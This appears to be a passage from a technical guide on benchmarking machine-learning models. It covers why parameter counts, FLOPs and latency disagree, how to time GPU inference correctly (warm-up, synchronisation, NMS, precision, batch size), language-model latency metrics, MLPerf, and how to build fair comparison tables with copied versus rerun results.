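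In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues generalised from such cases, arguing that the same models can rank differently by parameter count, operations and speed, so authors who report only one may mislead readers, perhaps without realising it. They called this the efficiency misnomer.

One experiment compared an ordinary transformer with a Universal Transformer, which reuses its layers, and a Switch Transformer, which contains expert subnetworks. For a given quality, the Universal Transformer needed few parameters but many operations. The Switch Transformer had many parameters but a good trade-off between quality and both operations and speed.

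In one comparison of two enlarged vision transformers, a 48-layer version was more accurate than a version with fewer but wider layers and similar numbers of parameters and operations. This advantage largely disappeared when the models were compared by time, because each layer needs the previous layer's output before it can start, whereas a processor can do much of the work within a wide layer at once.

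Published models of different types showed the same pattern. EfficientNets were among the most accurate models for a given number of parameters or operations, but Swin Transformers were more accurate at a given speed. This is partly because EfficientNet was optimised for FLOPs.

The measures often agree. Desislavov and colleagues found a correlation between parameters and FLOPs of 0.772 for convolutional networks and 0.994 for transformers, because designers usually enlarge a network in several ways at once. Dehghani and colleagues accept that one measure may be enough to compare versions of a single model family, but their experiments with patch size and depth show that this can fail.

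Matching two models on a measure such as parameter count or computation can also make a comparison unfair. Matching parameter counts is unfair to mixture-of-experts models, which are designed to add parameters without adding much computation. Matching computation can be unfair to the baseline. Perceiver IO's developers compared it with a version of the language model BERT that they had shrunk until both models needed similar computation. This left BERT with 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while Perceiver IO had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. Dehghani and colleagues recommend showing results for several kinds of matching when no single one is fair.

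### Why fewer operations may save no time

*The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the mismatch between the number of arithmetic operations and running time to the software that runs a model. The graphics processor (GPU) does the arithmetic, but the CPU has to launch each operation. If the operations are small, the GPU finishes each one before the next arrives and is idle much of the time. The running time then depends mainly on how many operations the CPU launches and hardly at all on their size.

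They showed this with BERT in the PyTorch software, changing one thing at a time.

| Version | Time for one run (ms) |
|---|---|
| One text of 128 tokens | 13.6 |
| Four texts at once | 13.4 |
| One text of 512 tokens | 13.4 |
| One text of 128 tokens, layers twice as wide | 13.4 |

Doubling the width nearly quadruples the number of multiplications, but it took no extra time. Doing fewer multiplications may not save time either. The Funnel Transformer shortens the text between layers and needs 42% fewer MACs than BERT, yet it made predictions more slowly. The shortening steps add operations that the CPU has to launch.

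Software that compiles the whole network in advance reduces this overhead. ONNX Runtime, one such system, gave an average speed-up of 71% over PyTorch for single inputs at 16 bits. With more than 16 inputs at once, the choice of software made little difference because arithmetic took most of the time. Faster hardware makes the overhead more noticeable. BERT processed single inputs more slowly on an A100 GPU than on the older V100, although the A100 can do 2.75 times as much arithmetic per second. The experiments cover moderately sized language, speech and vision models on one GPU, so the results may not apply to much larger models that run across several GPUs.

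Asare and colleagues found a similar effect in 2026 with much newer software. MobileViT-S needs 1.24 billion MACs, compared with 4.13 billion for ResNet50, but it took longer to process a single image on a GPU (7.6 milliseconds compared with 5.4). They attribute this to the overhead of launching operations. MobileViT-S was faster with 32 images at once, at 444 images per second compared with 337, and for single images on a CPU.

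Even for a single convolution layer, the number of operations does not determine the running time. In one experiment on an RTX 4090 GPU, Barba Roque and Cruz enlarged the filters and shrank the image so that the number of operations stayed about the same, but the running time mostly rose. The GPU can divide work across image positions more easily than across the positions within a filter.

They also found sudden jumps in running time. Going from 256 to 257 output channels, for example, added much more time than expected from one extra channel. In that experiment, layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of four ran 17% to 20% faster than the others. They suspect that the GPU's memory sizes and its choice between convolution programs are responsible. The earlier study's formula for converting FLOPs into time usually underestimated the time on the new GPU. Because that study left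 out details, they could not tell how much of the error came from the hardware.

### Evidence from object detectors

Robinson and colleagues' tables for RF-DETR contain some of the clearest recent disagreements. All the models below were timed on the same type of GPU. The detectors in the second pair differ only in their backbone, and the counts appear to cover the whole detector. The third pair consists of two versions that also outline each object.

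| Model | Parameters (millions) | GFLOPs | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-FINE nano | 3.8 | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| RF-DETR nano | 30.5 | 31.9 | 2.3 |
| Detector with SigLIPv2 backbone | 105.1 | 81.6 | 4.8 |
| Detector with SAM2 Hiera-S backbone | 44.0 | 109.1 | 11.2 |
| RF-DETR-Seg nano | 33.6 | 50.0 | 3.4 |
| RF-DETR-Seg 2XL | 38.6 | 435.3 | 21.8 |

RF-DETR nano has eight times as many parameters as D-FINE nano, but it takes only 0.2 milliseconds longer to run and is 5.3 points more accurate on COCO. Someone choosing a detector by parameter count would probably reject it. D-FINE nano could still be the better choice on a device with very little memory.

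The detector with the SAM2 backbone has fewer than half the parameters of the one with SigLIPv2 but takes more than twice as long to make a prediction. It needs a third more operations, which explains only part of the difference in time. Robinson and colleagues point out that compilers contain highly optimised code for standard attention layers, and that the designers of Hiera, the SAM2 backbone, did not test its speed against such code.

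For the last pair, the number of operations is a fairly good guide to latency. The larger version has only 15% more parameters, but 8.7 times as many operations and 6.4 times the latency. RF-DETR versions can differ in image resolution and patch size, which affect computation much more than the number of parameters.

In other recent detectors, latency does not always change in proportion to parameters and operations. In *Le-DETR* (2026), the medium version of the detector has about twice the parameters and operations of YOLOv10-B but takes 4.45 milliseconds instead of 5.19. By contrast, *D-FINE* (2024) reports that removing certain layers from its starting model cut operations by 12% and latency by 13%. In *YOLOv10* (2024), a series of changes to a small detector cut its parameters by 45% and its operations by 27%, but its latency by only 5%.

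### What each count is good for

Parameter counts are most useful for ruling models out. Multiplying the count by the bytes per parameter gives the minimum memory the weights need, unless the software loads them in parts. Microcontrollers, the tiny computers in many cheap devices, typically have tens to hundreds of kilobytes of memory, according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues. Even at 8 bits, D-FINE nano needs 3.8 MB for its weights, so there is no need to test it on such a chip. The 93 kB heartbeat classifier that Silva and colleagues describe might fit, but confirming this would require measuring its peak memory.

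The number of operations is useful because it does not depend on the machine. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026), a study of image networks, uses MACs as its main measure of efficiency because background programs and overheating can distort measured times. For the same reason, a MAC count copied from an earlier paper can be more reliable than a copied latency, if the image size and counting rules match. MAC counts also give a reasonable first estimate of how much more computation a larger image or longer text will need.

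Neither count can replace a measurement of time or energy. *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (2026) varied the design of several networks and concluded that parameter count should not be used as a proxy for energy use. Model C has 8 million parameters and Model B has 11 million, so C will probably be a smaller download if both are stored at the same precision. The lower count is only weak evidence that C will run faster or drain a phone's battery more slowly.

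## Measuring prediction time

Timing models B and C directly involves many choices, and published times for one network can differ far more than published accuracies. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (Dimitrovski, Spasev and colleagues, 2026) reports times for a small fruit detector, YOLO26s, on one desktop GPU. The same trained detector took from 1.05 to 25.5 milliseconds per image, depending on the software, the numerical precision and the steps included in the timing.

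### One measurement from start to finish

To time model C on a GPU, we first load the weights and switch the network to prediction mode, which turns off the parts used only in training. We leave loading out of the timing because it happens only once and can take seconds. If the software also compiles the network for a particular processor, we should do this on the machine being tested, because a version compiled for a different GPU may run slowly or not at all.

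The next step is the warm-up, a series of unrecorded runs. During the first runs, the software reserves memory and may still be choosing the fastest way to do each operation. If the first run takes 900 ms and the next 99 take 6 ms each, the average is 14.9 ms, even though almost every run took 6 ms. The length of the warm-up varies a lot between papers. *WasteBench* (Bekhouche, Zidi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of detectors that find rubbish in pictures, used five runs. *GTR* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a new family of detectors, used at least 200.

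Timing can start before the program opens the image file, once the decoded picture is in main memory, or once the prepared input is on the GPU. The last option leaves out the transfer from main memory to the GPU, which can matter for a fast model. A picture of 640 by 640 pixels with three colour channels takes up 4.9 MB at 32 bits per value, so the transfer takes about 0.4 ms over a connection that carries 12 GB per second.

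The most serious mistake is to stop the clock too early. The CPU hands operations to the GPU and carries on without waiting for the results. If handing them over takes 0.5 ms and the GPU needs 6 ms to finish, a clock that stops when the CPU is free again shows 0.5 ms, and the model looks twelve times as fast as it is. The program therefore has to wait for the GPU before it reads the clock. In PyTorch, the central part looks like this:

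```
with torch.inference_mode():
    for _ in range(100):
        model(x)                  # warm-up
    torch.cuda.synchronize()      # finish all earlier work
    start = time.perf_counter()
    y = model(x)
    torch.cuda.synchronize()      # wait for the GPU
    stop = time.perf_counter()
```

Waiting for pending work to finish before starting the timer keeps leftover warm-up work out of the timed run. If the program doesn't also wait before stopping the timer, the missing time is often counted in the next step. Copying the result back to main memory forces the program to wait for the network to finish, so post-processing seems slow and the network seems fast.

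Post-processing turns the network's raw output into an answer. For the leaf classifier, this means picking the disease with the highest score, which takes almost no time, but for an object detector it can take a noticeable share of the total prediction time.

After the clock stops, the program repeats the measurement many times. The median summarizes a typical run well but does not show how slow the slowest runs are. If 90 of 100 runs take 6 ms and 10 take 40 ms, the median is 6 ms, the mean is 9.4 ms and the 95th percentile is 40 ms. A video camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 ms for each frame, so one frame in ten would be late. Estimating high percentiles requires many runs, since the 99th percentile of 50 runs is essentially the slowest one.

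Dimitrovski and colleagues timed YOLO26s with three different starting and stopping points. The table gives their results in milliseconds for a set of apple photographs. TensorRT is NVIDIA's software for compiling a trained network to run faster on NVIDIA processors.

| Timed steps | PyTorch, 32 bits | PyTorch, 16 bits | TensorRT, 32 bits | TensorRT, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 5.94 | 6.14 | 2.21 | 1.05 |
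| Also preparing the image and post-processing | 7.46 | 7.76 | 3.72 | 2.55 |
| Also reading and decoding the file | 25.47 | 25.20 | Not measured | Not measured |

With 16-bit TensorRT, the network accounts for less than half of the 2.55 ms prediction time, so doubling its speed would save only about 0.5 ms. In the PyTorch measurements, reading and decoding the file takes about 18 ms, three times as long as the network. On a set of mango photographs with smaller files, the total was 13.1 ms, although the network took the same time.

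### Latency and throughput

A GPU can process several images together. If a batch of 32 takes 256 ms, the throughput is 32 / 0.256 = 125 images per second, or 8 ms per image. This 8 ms is an average, because all 32 results arrive together after 256 ms. A table that lists 8 ms for this model beside 9 ms for another model at batch size 1 compares an average over a batch with the time needed to get one result.

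If the images arrive one at a time, the delay is even longer. At 100 images per second, the first image in a batch of 32 waits 310 ms for the other 31 and then 256 ms for the result, a total of 566 ms. This is acceptable for sorting an archive of leaf photographs overnight, but not for a robot that has to steer around a plant.

Larger batches usually raise throughput because they give the GPU more work to do at once, but the gain can be small, and throughput can even fall. Feng and colleagues ran their models on DRIVE AGX Thor, an NVIDIA computer for cars.

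| Model | Batch of 1: time (ms) | Batch of 1: images per second | Batch of 8: time (ms) | Batch of 8: images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-S, detection | 2.3 | 438 | 14.0 | 571 |
| GTR-X, detection | 4.1 | 245 | 32.7 | 245 |
| GTR-SemSeg-S, labelling every pixel | 3.6 | 279 | 37.0 | 216 |

The smallest detector gains 30% in throughput but takes six times as long to return its first result. The largest gains no throughput, and the third model, which uses larger images, becomes slower per image. Feng and colleagues link this to limited memory bandwidth.

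Reported throughput is often just the reciprocal of latency. *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (VCR, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) lists 233 frames per second and 4.3 ms for its smallest detector, and 1,000 / 4.3 is about 233. The throughput figure therefore adds no information, and it doesn't show how many images per second the GPU could process with larger batches.

The conversion also fails when several stages work at the same time. Suppose a video system decodes, detects and tracks, and each stage takes 20 ms. While one frame is in the tracker, the next is in the detector and a third is in the decoder. The system handles 50 frames per second, but each frame takes 60 ms to pass through. Dimitrovski and colleagues built such a system on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer for robots and cameras. It reached 45 to 54 frames per second, while the detector alone processed 67 similar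 images per second. They also ran the system at the camera's rate of 30 frames per second and checked that it lost no frames, which is closer to what a user needs to know.

### The RF-DETR latency study

Researchers in object detection often time competing models again on their own hardware, but the new times don't always match the earlier ones. The D-FINE paper timed LW-DETR 25% faster than the LW-DETR paper did. In 2025 Robinson and colleagues examined such differences while comparing their RF-DETR with five other families of detectors on an NVIDIA T4 GPU.

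They attribute the gaps mainly to power throttling. A GPU lowers its clock speed when it draws too much power or gets too hot, so a model's measured prediction time depends on what the GPU was doing just before. To counter this, they propose pausing for 200 ms between runs, which they tested on the medium-sized version of each detector.

| Detector | No pause (ms) | 200 ms pause (ms) | 800 ms pause (ms) |
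|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| YOLOv11 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| RT-DETR | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| LW-DETR | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| D-FINE | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| RF-DETR | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Pausing for longer than 200 ms made almost no difference, so pausing does steady the results. But the largest change is 0.3 ms, or about 6%, and for LW-DETR it is 0.2 ms, so throttling on this GPU is much too small to explain a 25% gap. A GPU with worse cooling might throttle more, or the gap might come from the software. Robinson and colleagues found that CUDA graphs, which let the CPU launch a whole sequence of operations at once, sped up LW-DETR but not D-FINE. They did not test whether this kind of difference explains the 25% gap.

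A program that pauses for 200 ms after every image handles fewer than five images per second, so the result is the latency of a cool GPU that sits idle between images. Robinson and colleagues state that the method does not measure sustained throughput. For a camera that runs all day, it is better to time the model under continuous load. On the Jetson, Dimitrovski and colleagues ran each version for 60 seconds without a break, with the processor's clock speeds fixed and the fan on. The temperature stayed below 55 °C.

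### Removing duplicate boxes

Many detectors draw several overlapping boxes around one object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes all boxes that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. If a detector draws three boxes around one apple with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, NMS keeps only the first.

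RT-DETR, D-FINE and RF-DETR are designed to give one box per object, so they don't need a step to remove duplicate boxes. YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 do, but Robinson and colleagues report that papers on YOLO models often leave this step out of the latency. This favours the YOLO models in a comparison, because their measured time ends before the final boxes are ready. Similarly, for YOLO models that outline each object, the usual timing stops before the program has produced the outlines.

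The time NMS takes depends on how many boxes reach it, and therefore on the confidence threshold. Robinson and colleagues discarded boxes below 0.01, while Feng and colleagues used a threshold of 0.001. A lower threshold makes NMS take longer, but it can also raise the accuracy score because a few of the low-confidence boxes are correct. The number of boxes also varies from image to image, so Feng and colleagues timed the detectors that need NMS on all 5,000 COCO validation images.

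Accuracy can depend on this step too. YOLOv11's medium version has a published score of 51.5 AP at 4.7 ms. (AP, or average precision, rates from 0 to 100 how well a detector finds objects and places its boxes.) Robinson and colleagues measured 48.3 AP at 5.2 ms with 16-bit TensorRT. Part of the loss comes from using 16 bits, since they got 49.7 AP at 32 bits. They suspect the rest arises because the published accuracy relies on a different form of NMS from the one users normally run.

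### Accuracy and speed from the same file

Papers often report the accuracy of a 32-bit model and the latency of a 16-bit copy. The copy may be less accurate, and Robinson and colleagues found an extreme example of this in the medium version of D-FINE.

| Version of D-FINE | AP on COCO | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 55.1 | 13.9 |
| 16 bits, naive conversion | 0.5 | Not given |
| 16 bits, corrected conversion | 55.0 | 5.4 |

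Naively converting the detector from 32-bit to 16-bit made it useless. A small change to the export code fixed this. The code now uses version 17 of the operations in ONNX, a common file format for moving models between programs. Someone who had timed the faulty file but copied the accuracy from the 32-bit one could have reported excellent results for a detector that did not work. Robinson and colleagues therefore ask researchers to measure accuracy and latency on the same file. They make an exception for two experimental versions of their own detector that performed poorly at 16 bits, and label those accuracies as upper bounds.

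Precision can also change which model is faster. At 32 bits, D-FINE's medium version takes 13.9 ms and RF-DETR's takes 20.5 ms, but at 16 bits they take 5.4 ms and 4.4 ms. VCR and colleagues cite the RF-DETR study and measured both accuracy and speed in 32-bit PyTorch for their main results. Using the same format for both satisfies the same-file rule, but it favours models that do well at 32 bits, even if most users would convert them. They also give 16-bit TensorRT results in a supplement.

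Robinson and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, because their own detector, RF-DETR, competes with the others they timed. For example, they used CUDA graphs, which help RF-DETR but not D-FINE. But CUDA graphs are a normal choice when speed matters, and the times they measured for D-FINE, LW-DETR and RT-DETR are all shorter than the published ones. They have also released their timing tool, so the developers of the other detectors can check the results.

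Their comparison with GroundingDINO, a detector that takes the names of objects as text, needs more caution. They report that the largest standard version of RF-DETR runs 20 times as fast, but RF-DETR ran in TensorRT, while GroundingDINO, which did not support TensorRT, ran in PyTorch. The tables mark this with a star. In the fruit study, moving one detector from 32-bit PyTorch to 16-bit TensorRT made the network 5.7 times as fast, so the software could explain a good part of the 20-fold difference.

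### When lower precision saves no time

Using 16 bits per value instead of 32 halves the data a processor has to move, and many GPUs do 16-bit arithmetic much faster. Whether this saves time depends on the model and the software. Bekhouche and colleagues timed four detectors at batch size 1 in ordinary PyTorch on an NVIDIA L4 GPU.

| Detector | 32 bits (ms) | 16 bits (ms) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
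| YOLO26-s | 11.5 | 17.4 | +51% |
| RF-DETR-small | 17.1 | 21.1 | +23% |
| Faster R-CNN | 68.8 | 39.0 | −43% |
| OWLv2-Base | 277.0 | 166.5 | −40% |

The two largest models became much faster and the two smallest became slower. YOLO26-s also used more energy, 0.54 joules per image instead of 0.33. Bekhouche and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but suspect that converting values and launching operations takes longer than the arithmetic in a small model. That fits the earlier finding that a GPU often waits for the CPU when the operations are small. The computer was also running other jobs, which may have disturbed the timing, and there were only five warm-up runs.

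They did not measure accuracy again at 16 bits, so the table can't show how much accuracy, if any, the faster versions of Faster R-CNN and OWLv2 lose. They also tried an 8-bit version of YOLO26-s on a CPU. It took 153.7 ms instead of 44.7 ms, but it ran in different software, so the comparison is not a fair test of 8-bit arithmetic.

Dimitrovski and colleagues separated the effects of software and numerical precision by running the same trained mango detector in five versions on the Jetson and measuring the accuracy of each. Accuracy is the average precision, from 0 to 1, and prediction time covers every step from an image in memory to the final boxes.

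| Version | Accuracy | Network only (ms) | Full prediction (ms) | Energy per image (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 32 bits | 0.7228 | 29.2 | 36.7 | 0.48 |
| PyTorch, 16 bits | 0.7233 | 29.5 | 36.8 | 0.39 |
| TensorRT, 32 bits | 0.7205 | 12.2 | 19.5 | 0.29 |
| TensorRT, 16 bits | 0.7208 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 0.17 |
| TensorRT, 8 bits | 0.7015 | 6.1 | 13.4 | 0.14 |

In PyTorch, going from 32 to 16 bits saved no time, as with the small models in WasteBench. In TensorRT, it halved the network's time with almost no loss of accuracy. A statement such as "16 bits doubles the speed" is therefore incomplete without the name of the software. The 8-bit version was no faster than the 16-bit one and lost about 2 points of accuracy, or between 2 and 4 points on the other three fruits. Its only advantage was slightly lower energy use.

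### Two timing rules compared

Feng et al. and Dimitrovski et al. both describe their procedures in detail, but they measure different things. The second column below covers the TensorRT tests on the desktop GPU.

| | Feng and colleagues | Dimitrovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | RTX 4090 | RTX 5060 Ti |
| Software | Compiled PyTorch with CUDA graphs | TensorRT |
| Precision | 16 bits | 32 and 16 bits |
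| Batch size | 1 | 1 |
| Warm-up | 200 to 300 runs | 100 runs |
| Clock | Time stamps on the GPU | CPU clock, with a wait before and after each run |
| Timed steps | Network, plus NMS for models that need it | Network alone, and the full prediction |
| Images | 1,000 or 5,000 | Up to 200, in five rounds |
| Accuracy of the timed version | Copied from the original papers for rival models | Measured again for every version |

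The first rule suits a comparison of network designs because it excludes image preparation. The second is more useful for choosing a model for a device, since the user also waits for that preparation. Feng and colleagues' rule does not guarantee that accuracy and latency come from the same file. They had to rewrite small parts of RF-DETR before it would compile, but they checked that the rewritten version gave exactly the same outputs.

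For their own models on the car computer, they compared the outputs of the 16-bit version with those of the 32-bit original. The two were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9989, where 1 means the outputs point in exactly the same direction. This kind of check is quick and would probably catch a failure as bad as D-FINE's, but it doesn't show how much a small difference in outputs reduces accuracy.

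They used the median prediction time for all comparisons, and in two cases the order of the models depends on this choice. Their large model and RF-DETR's large model have similar prediction times.

| Model | Minimum (ms) | Mean (ms) | Median (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-L | 1.902 | 1.908 | 1.908 |
| RF-DETR-L | 1.805 | 1.952 | 1.968 |

GTR-L has lower mean and median times than RF-DETR-L, but RF-DETR-L has the fastest single run. The small versions show the same pattern. The median is the better choice for a typical user, but GTR-L's lead is only 0.06 ms, and Feng and colleagues timed each model in a single session. Robinson and colleagues found that recompiling the same model in TensorRT can shift its latency by up to 0.1 ms, so they report only one decimal place. Compiled PyTorch on a faster GPU may vary less, but without repeated sessions the measurements don't justify three decimal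 places.

RF-DETR's small version appears in three of these papers, which shows how little a copied latency is worth.

| Paper | GPU | Software and precision | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | RTX 4090 | Compiled PyTorch, 16 bits | 1.3 |
| Robinson and colleagues | T4 | TensorRT, 16 bits | 3.5 |
| Bekhouche and colleagues | L4 | Ordinary PyTorch, 32 bits | 17.1 |

The longest time is 13 times the shortest. Hardware alone can't explain this, because the L4 is a newer and faster GPU than the T4. Bekhouche and colleagues also included image preparation and post-processing in their measurement.

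The ratio between two models' prediction times carries over from one paper to another better than the times themselves. RF-DETR's small version takes 35% longer than the small YOLO26 in Feng and colleagues' measurements, and in WasteBench it takes 49% longer at 32-bit precision and 21% longer at 16-bit. Ratios are not safe to copy either, because whether the medium version of D-FINE or RF-DETR was faster depended on the precision.

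VCR and colleagues could not time the rival method FRANCK because its code is not public. They instead used the speed of another method built on the same detector and marked the number with a footnote. This is reasonable if the two methods differ only in training, which does not affect prediction time.

### What to report with a time

A reader can interpret a prediction time only if the paper gives the conditions under which it was measured. For the leaf classifier, a complete description of these conditions could look like this:

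| Item | Model C |
|---|---|
| Device | NVIDIA T4 GPU |
| Power limit and cooling | 70 watts, fan-cooled server, continuous load |
| Software | TensorRT 10.4, CUDA 12.4 |
| Precision | 16 bits |
| Batch size | 1 |
| Input size | 224 × 224 pixels |
| Timed steps | From the decoded photograph in main memory to the name of the disease |
| Number of runs | 2,000, after 100 warm-up runs |
| Latency | Median 6.0 ms, 95th percentile 6.3 ms, 99th percentile 7.1 ms |
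| Accuracy of the timed file | 93.0% |

The figure in the last row differs slightly from the 93.1% in the original table because the timed file uses 16 bits. Small computers such as the Jetson have several power modes, so their entries should name the mode used. Bekhouche and colleagues ran each detector at its default image size, so the sizes differed between detectors. This is a fair way to compare finished products, but readers need to know about it.

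### Language models

A single latency says little about a language model, because it writes its reply one token at a time. It first processes the whole prompt and then produces the tokens in sequence. Two numbers describe this:

- Time to first token (TTFT) is the wait from sending the request to receiving the first token. It grows with the length of the prompt and includes any time the request spends in a queue.
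- Time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap between the later tokens. Its inverse is the speed in tokens per second that one user sees.

A reply of n tokens takes

total time = TTFT + (n − 1) × TPOT

Suppose model P has a TTFT of 0.3 seconds and a TPOT of 20 ms, and model Q has a TTFT of 1.2 seconds and a TPOT of 10 ms. After the first token, Q generates 100 tokens per second and P only 50, but P finishes first on any reply of up to 90 tokens. For a reply of 300 tokens, P takes 6.3 seconds and Q takes 4.2. Which model is faster depends on the length of the reply, so a comparison should state the length of both the prompt and the reply.

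"Tokens per second" can also refer to the total output of a server. If a server answers 64 users at once and each receives 25 tokens per second, its throughput is 1,600 tokens per second. A single user on an otherwise idle server might get 60. Serving more users at once usually raises the server's throughput but slows the output each user receives, as a larger batch does for images, so the number of simultaneous requests belongs in the table too.

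Speeds in tokens per second are not directly comparable between models that split text differently. If one model needs 1,000 tokens for a text and writes 50 per second, it takes 20 seconds. A model that needs only 800 tokens for the same text and writes 45 per second takes about 18 seconds, so it finishes first despite writing fewer tokens per second.

Time to first token (TTFT) can be misleading for models that reason before answering. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens per second, the user waits 20 seconds for the answer to begin. A TTFT measured to the first reasoning token excludes this wait. For such models, the time to the first token of the answer and the time to the complete answer are more informative.

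Times measured over the internet also include network delays and any slowdown from other work on the provider's servers. Some providers store the processed form of a prompt, so sending the same prompt twice can make the second time to first token much shorter. Such tests should use fresh prompts and spread the requests over several days.

### MLPerf Inference

MLPerf Inference is a standard set of speed tests run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Companies submit results for their hardware and software, and other participants can review them before publication. A shared program called LoadGen, which can simulate four kinds of use, sends the requests and records the times, so submitters don't write their own timing code.

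| Scenario | How requests arrive | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Single stream | One at a time, each after the previous answer | 90th percentile of latency |
| Multistream | Eight inputs at a time | 99th percentile of latency |
| Server | At random moments | Highest request rate that still meets a latency limit |
| Offline | All at once | Throughput |

The server scenario combines latency and throughput in one number. A system can't raise its score with huge batches, because too many answers would then miss the latency limit, which usually applies to 99% of requests. Language models have separate limits on TTFT and TPOT. In the April 2025 round, the standard server test for Llama 2 70B allowed 2 seconds to the first token and 200 ms for each later one, while a new interactive test allowed 450 ms and 40 ms. MLCommons changes models and limits between rounds, so a result should always come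 with its round number.

In the closed division, the main category, everyone runs the same models and may not retrain them. Submitters may lower the precision, but the modified model must usually keep at least 99% of the reference model's accuracy. Under such a rule, a version of D-FINE would need an AP of about 54.5, so the corrected 16-bit file would pass and the naive one would fail. Timed runs normally last at least ten minutes, long enough for heat and power limits to take effect.

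However, MLPerf is designed to compare machines, whereas a new network has to be compared with other models. The closed division can't be used to test whether model C is faster than model B, because neither is on its list. The open division accepts other models, but its entries differ in too many ways to rank directly. A more practical option is to apply MLPerf's method to B and C by running both on one device with LoadGen, which is free, under the same scenario and with the same accuracy check.

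## Building a table that supports a fair comparison

The table below is invented. It compares a new image classifier, N, with two earlier ones, A and B, on a public dataset with an official test set of 2,000 images. The last column contains details that readers would normally have to look up in three papers.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Parameters (millions) | Time per image (ms) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
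| A | 95.0 | 25 | 8 | Random split; batches of 32 on a server GPU |
| B | 93.8 | 3.9 | Not given | Official test |
| N (new) | 94.2 | 3.2 | 4 | Official test; one image at a time on a small device |

Without the last column, N seems nearly as accurate as A in half the time, and better than B. Some cells can stay as they are, but others need a label or a new measurement.

| Cell | Decision | Reason |
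|---|---|---|
| A, accuracy | Rerun, or move to a separate column | The test images differ |
| A, parameters | Keep | The count does not depend on the split |
| A, time | Rerun or leave out | It is an average over a batch on other hardware |
| B, accuracy | Keep, marked as copied | The test images are the same |
| B, parameters | Keep | The count follows the same rule as N's |
| B, time | Measure | N's time means little without it |
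| N, accuracy | Keep | It must come from the file that was timed |
| N, parameters | Keep | Nothing to change |
| N, time | Keep and label | It needs the device, software, precision and batch size |

A's accuracy is the hardest entry to correct. Scoring A's released weights on the official test set would not give a valid result, though it would be easy to do. If A's random split put 80% of all images in the training set, A was trained on about 1,600 of the 2,000 official test images, with their labels.

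Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder*, describes making this mistake with two releases of a Russian text classifier. A change to the data had also changed the random split, so about 90% of the new validation rows for one task had been in the older release's training data. The older release scored 0.909 on that task and the newer one 0.647, which looked like a serious decline. On rows it had not seen, the older release scored only 0.650. (All three figures include some wrongly labelled rows, a separate error that the paper also reports.)

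Researchers comparing N with A therefore have to either retrain A on the official training images or train N on A's random split, if the list of files in that split was published. The second option often takes less work, because they already have working code for N.

B's copied accuracy can stay in the table, but it does not support a claim that N is more accurate. N classified 8 more images correctly than B. McNemar's test would find that difference significant only if there were at most 16 images that one model got right and the other got wrong. B would then have to misclassify at least 112 of the 116 images that N misclassified, and two different networks are unlikely to share that many errors.

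B's missing time is easier to fill in. Prediction time normally depends on a network's structure, not the values of its weights, so timing an untrained copy of B would be enough.

### The repaired table

Suppose N's authors retrain A, score B's released weights and time all three models on the small device, using 16-bit files.

| Model | Accuracy on the official test (%) | Source of the accuracy | Parameters (millions) | Median time for one image (ms) |
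|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.7 | Rerun, retrained (published: 95.0 on a random split) | 25 | 19 |
| B | 93.8 | Rerun, released weights (published: 93.8) | 3.9 | 5 |
| N | 94.2 | New result | 3.2 | 4 |

Suppose also that N disagrees with each of the other two on 90 images. The 95% interval for N's lead over B then runs from −0.5 to +1.3 points, and the interval for A's lead over N runs from −0.4 to +1.4. The strongest conclusion that survives is:

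> On this device, N takes 4 ms per image, compared with 5 ms for B and 19 ms for A, and it has the fewest parameters. We found no significant difference in accuracy between N and either baseline, but N could be up to 1.4 points less accurate than A.

This conclusion is about the three trained models. Claiming that N has a better architecture would require training each model several times, with comparable tuning.

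If the authors could not rerun anything, A's row would contain only its size. They could still write that N has 18% fewer parameters than B and scored 0.4 points higher on the same images, though the difference in score may be due to chance.

### A rule for copied numbers

A published accuracy can go in the same column as a new one if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. Did both models face the same test examples, with none removed?
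2. Did both scores come from the same metric and scoring code, with any threshold chosen by the same rule?
3. Did the baseline's authors keep the test data out of training and selection?
4. Does the number come from the paper whose authors ran the model, and not from a later table that repeats it?
5. Do other published scores for the same model and protocol roughly agree with it?

If a paper doesn't contain enough detail to show whether its setup matches that of the new model, it is safest to assume that the two differ. A claim about architecture also requires the training data, pretraining and tuning effort to match. Parameter counts are safe to copy if both papers count the same parts of the model, but prediction times are almost never safe to copy.

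When a copied accuracy fails one of these conditions, the remedy depends on what the baseline's authors released.

| Available | What to do |
|---|---|
| Predictions for each test example | Score them again with the new scoring code |
| Weights | Run them on the test set, after checking that training did not include it |
| Code but no weights | Train the model again |
| A full description only | Rebuild the model if that is affordable, and check it against the paper's numbers |
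| An incomplete description | Copy the score into a separate part of the table and base no claim on it |

Corley and colleagues propose marking results as "copied" or "rerun". These marks belong on each entry rather than each row, because one row can contain both kinds, such as a copied accuracy and a newly measured time. A rerun entry should also list the new settings. Corley and colleagues consider a table unfair if researchers ran only their own model and copied every baseline without notes on the protocol.

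If several copied scores come from a different protocol, putting them in a separate block with its own heading makes the difference hard to miss. Bold type should then mark the best score in each block rather than in the whole table.

Summary rows need the same care. Beskorovainyi printed a summary based on a random half of the comparable rows next to a table based on all 10,157. The summary showed a small advantage for the newer release, and this claim appeared in the release's public description before he withdrew it. On all the rows, the two releases were equally accurate.

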